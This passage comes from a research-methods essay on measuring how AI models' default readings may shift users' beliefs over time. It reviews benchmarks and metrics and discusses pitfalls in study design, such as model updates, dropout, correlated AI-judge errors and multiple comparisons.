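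*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) comes closer to measuring users' beliefs. Its benchmark contains 2,400 written or generated conversation histories, each covering 10 to 50 sessions with one user. Annotators scored the user's beliefs after every session, and models tried to predict those scores. The most useful of the four measures is the Evidence Sensitivity Index. It takes the share of sessions with new evidence in which the model changed its estimate and subtracts the equivalent share for selected sessions without new evidence. With access to earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored +0.63 and GPT-4o scored +0.42.

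Myakala and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that models are already shifting users' beliefs, but the design can't show this because the histories were complete before the models read them, so no user could respond. Their Drift Coherence Score should also fall when a model's estimate changes and the user's belief does not, but the formula multiplies the two changes. If the user's belief doesn't change, the product is zero and the model gets a perfect score however much its estimate changes.

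The idea behind the Evidence Sensitivity Index would still be useful in a trial with people, where it could help distinguish drift from revised beliefs. A manager who comes to favor units after months of unexplained unit figures has drifted, unless a good argument for units persuaded them. Researchers could record when participants receive new evidence and compare how often their ratings change with and without it.

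Other measures cover narrower kinds of change:

- **Variety of purpose.** Li and colleagues calculate the entropy of users' purposes within a session, such as completing a task or socializing. It rose 5.8% with the warm persona. It shows whether people do more varied things, not whether they adopt the assistant's readings.
- **Departure from a plan.** *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) labels each turn in which an assistant for older adults drifted during a session. This happened in 160 of 449 sessions, most often in the later middle part of the conversation.
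- **Change in a simulated person.** *SPASM* (2026) asks a model playing a character the same questions repeatedly and measures how far the meaning of its answers moves from the first set. The distance has no direction, so the same method applied to a manager could not distinguish movement toward the assistant's default from movement away from it.

Wu and colleagues calculate belief shift, including its direction, from real people's ratings. A long trial could apply this measure to each assigned default, counting movement toward that default as positive.

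### What could mislead a study

A model update during the trial could change a default, as Yang and colleagues found when they compared versions of GPT-4o. Researchers can ask the company to keep one version available, or run a fixed set of ambiguous requests every day to detect changes. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) provides a suitable measure, which compares two runs from one day with two from a later day and averages the four absolute differences. Differences between runs on the same day show how much of that average is due to randomness. In that paper, judgments changed less when the same chatbot was tested a month later than when another chatbot was used, so participants who use a second assistant may be a greater problem than updates.

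Users also change how they write. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found that the variety of 246 people's wording changed significantly when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. A manager who changes wording may have learned to work around the assistant, by typing "revenue", or may have adopted its reading, by typing "units sold". Researchers can't distinguish learning from drift using logs alone, which is another reason to survey people away from the assistant.

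*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) explains that two groups may send the same first message but different later ones because they have seen different replies. Discarding the early part of a trial, as experimenters sometimes do to let people settle in, would remove the most comparable messages and give more weight to those the assistants had already influenced. Researchers could instead keep the early messages and run each group's later requests through the other group's assistant.

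Researchers should also record the text that the model actually received, because a hidden step may have rewritten the user's prompt. In one version of the experiment in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), GPT-4 rewrote participants' prompts without their knowledge, often adding detail, before sending them to an image generator.

Some users will not have decided what they wanted, so they will have no original meaning to compare with the final one. Researchers can instead compare users of two assistants with opposite defaults. If undecided managers come to mean units with one assistant and revenue with the other, the assistants must have shaped what they meant.

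Dropout can hide drift as well as reduce the sample. Wittig and colleagues received 47 replies to their first monthly survey and 13 to the last, partly because some students no longer used the chatbot enough to qualify. At that rate, a study would need to start with about 360 people per group to finish with 100. The people who leave may be those the assistant's default readings suited least, so those who remain would seem to agree with the assistant more than users in general do.

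AI judges may share the defaults they are supposed to detect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company, because they accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. Shared errors also make adding judges less useful. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so together they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Both papers recommend checking judges against trusted answers. For silent assumptions, those answers should come from the users who made the requests.

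Repeated surveys can also change the behavior they measure. A manager who has to say each month what "sales" means will soon notice the ambiguity, and *q* will rise in both groups. Researchers could survey some people only at the end and compare them with those who answered every month. Mixing the question about sales with unrelated ones would make its purpose less obvious.

With many forks and several outcomes, some results will look significant by chance. If no drift occurs at any of 100 forks, testing each at the 5% level will still give about five significant results. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment on language models, and the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Vaccaro recommends publishing the exact model version, prompts, judge and analysis plan before collecting data.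 Researchers studying drift should also publish their list of forks and the direction in which they expect each one to move people.

Privacy limits all five steps, because the most informative data would link a person's requests to their beliefs and decisions over months. Akbulut and colleagues explained their study to participants afterward and let them request permanent deletion of their messages and survey answers. A drift study could also collect less data. Most of the analysis requires only the fork, the reading, whether the assistant flagged it, and the user's later rating. The company could extract those items without sharing the conversations, but outside researchers would then need another way to check the labels, such as a small sample of conversations that users have agreed to share.
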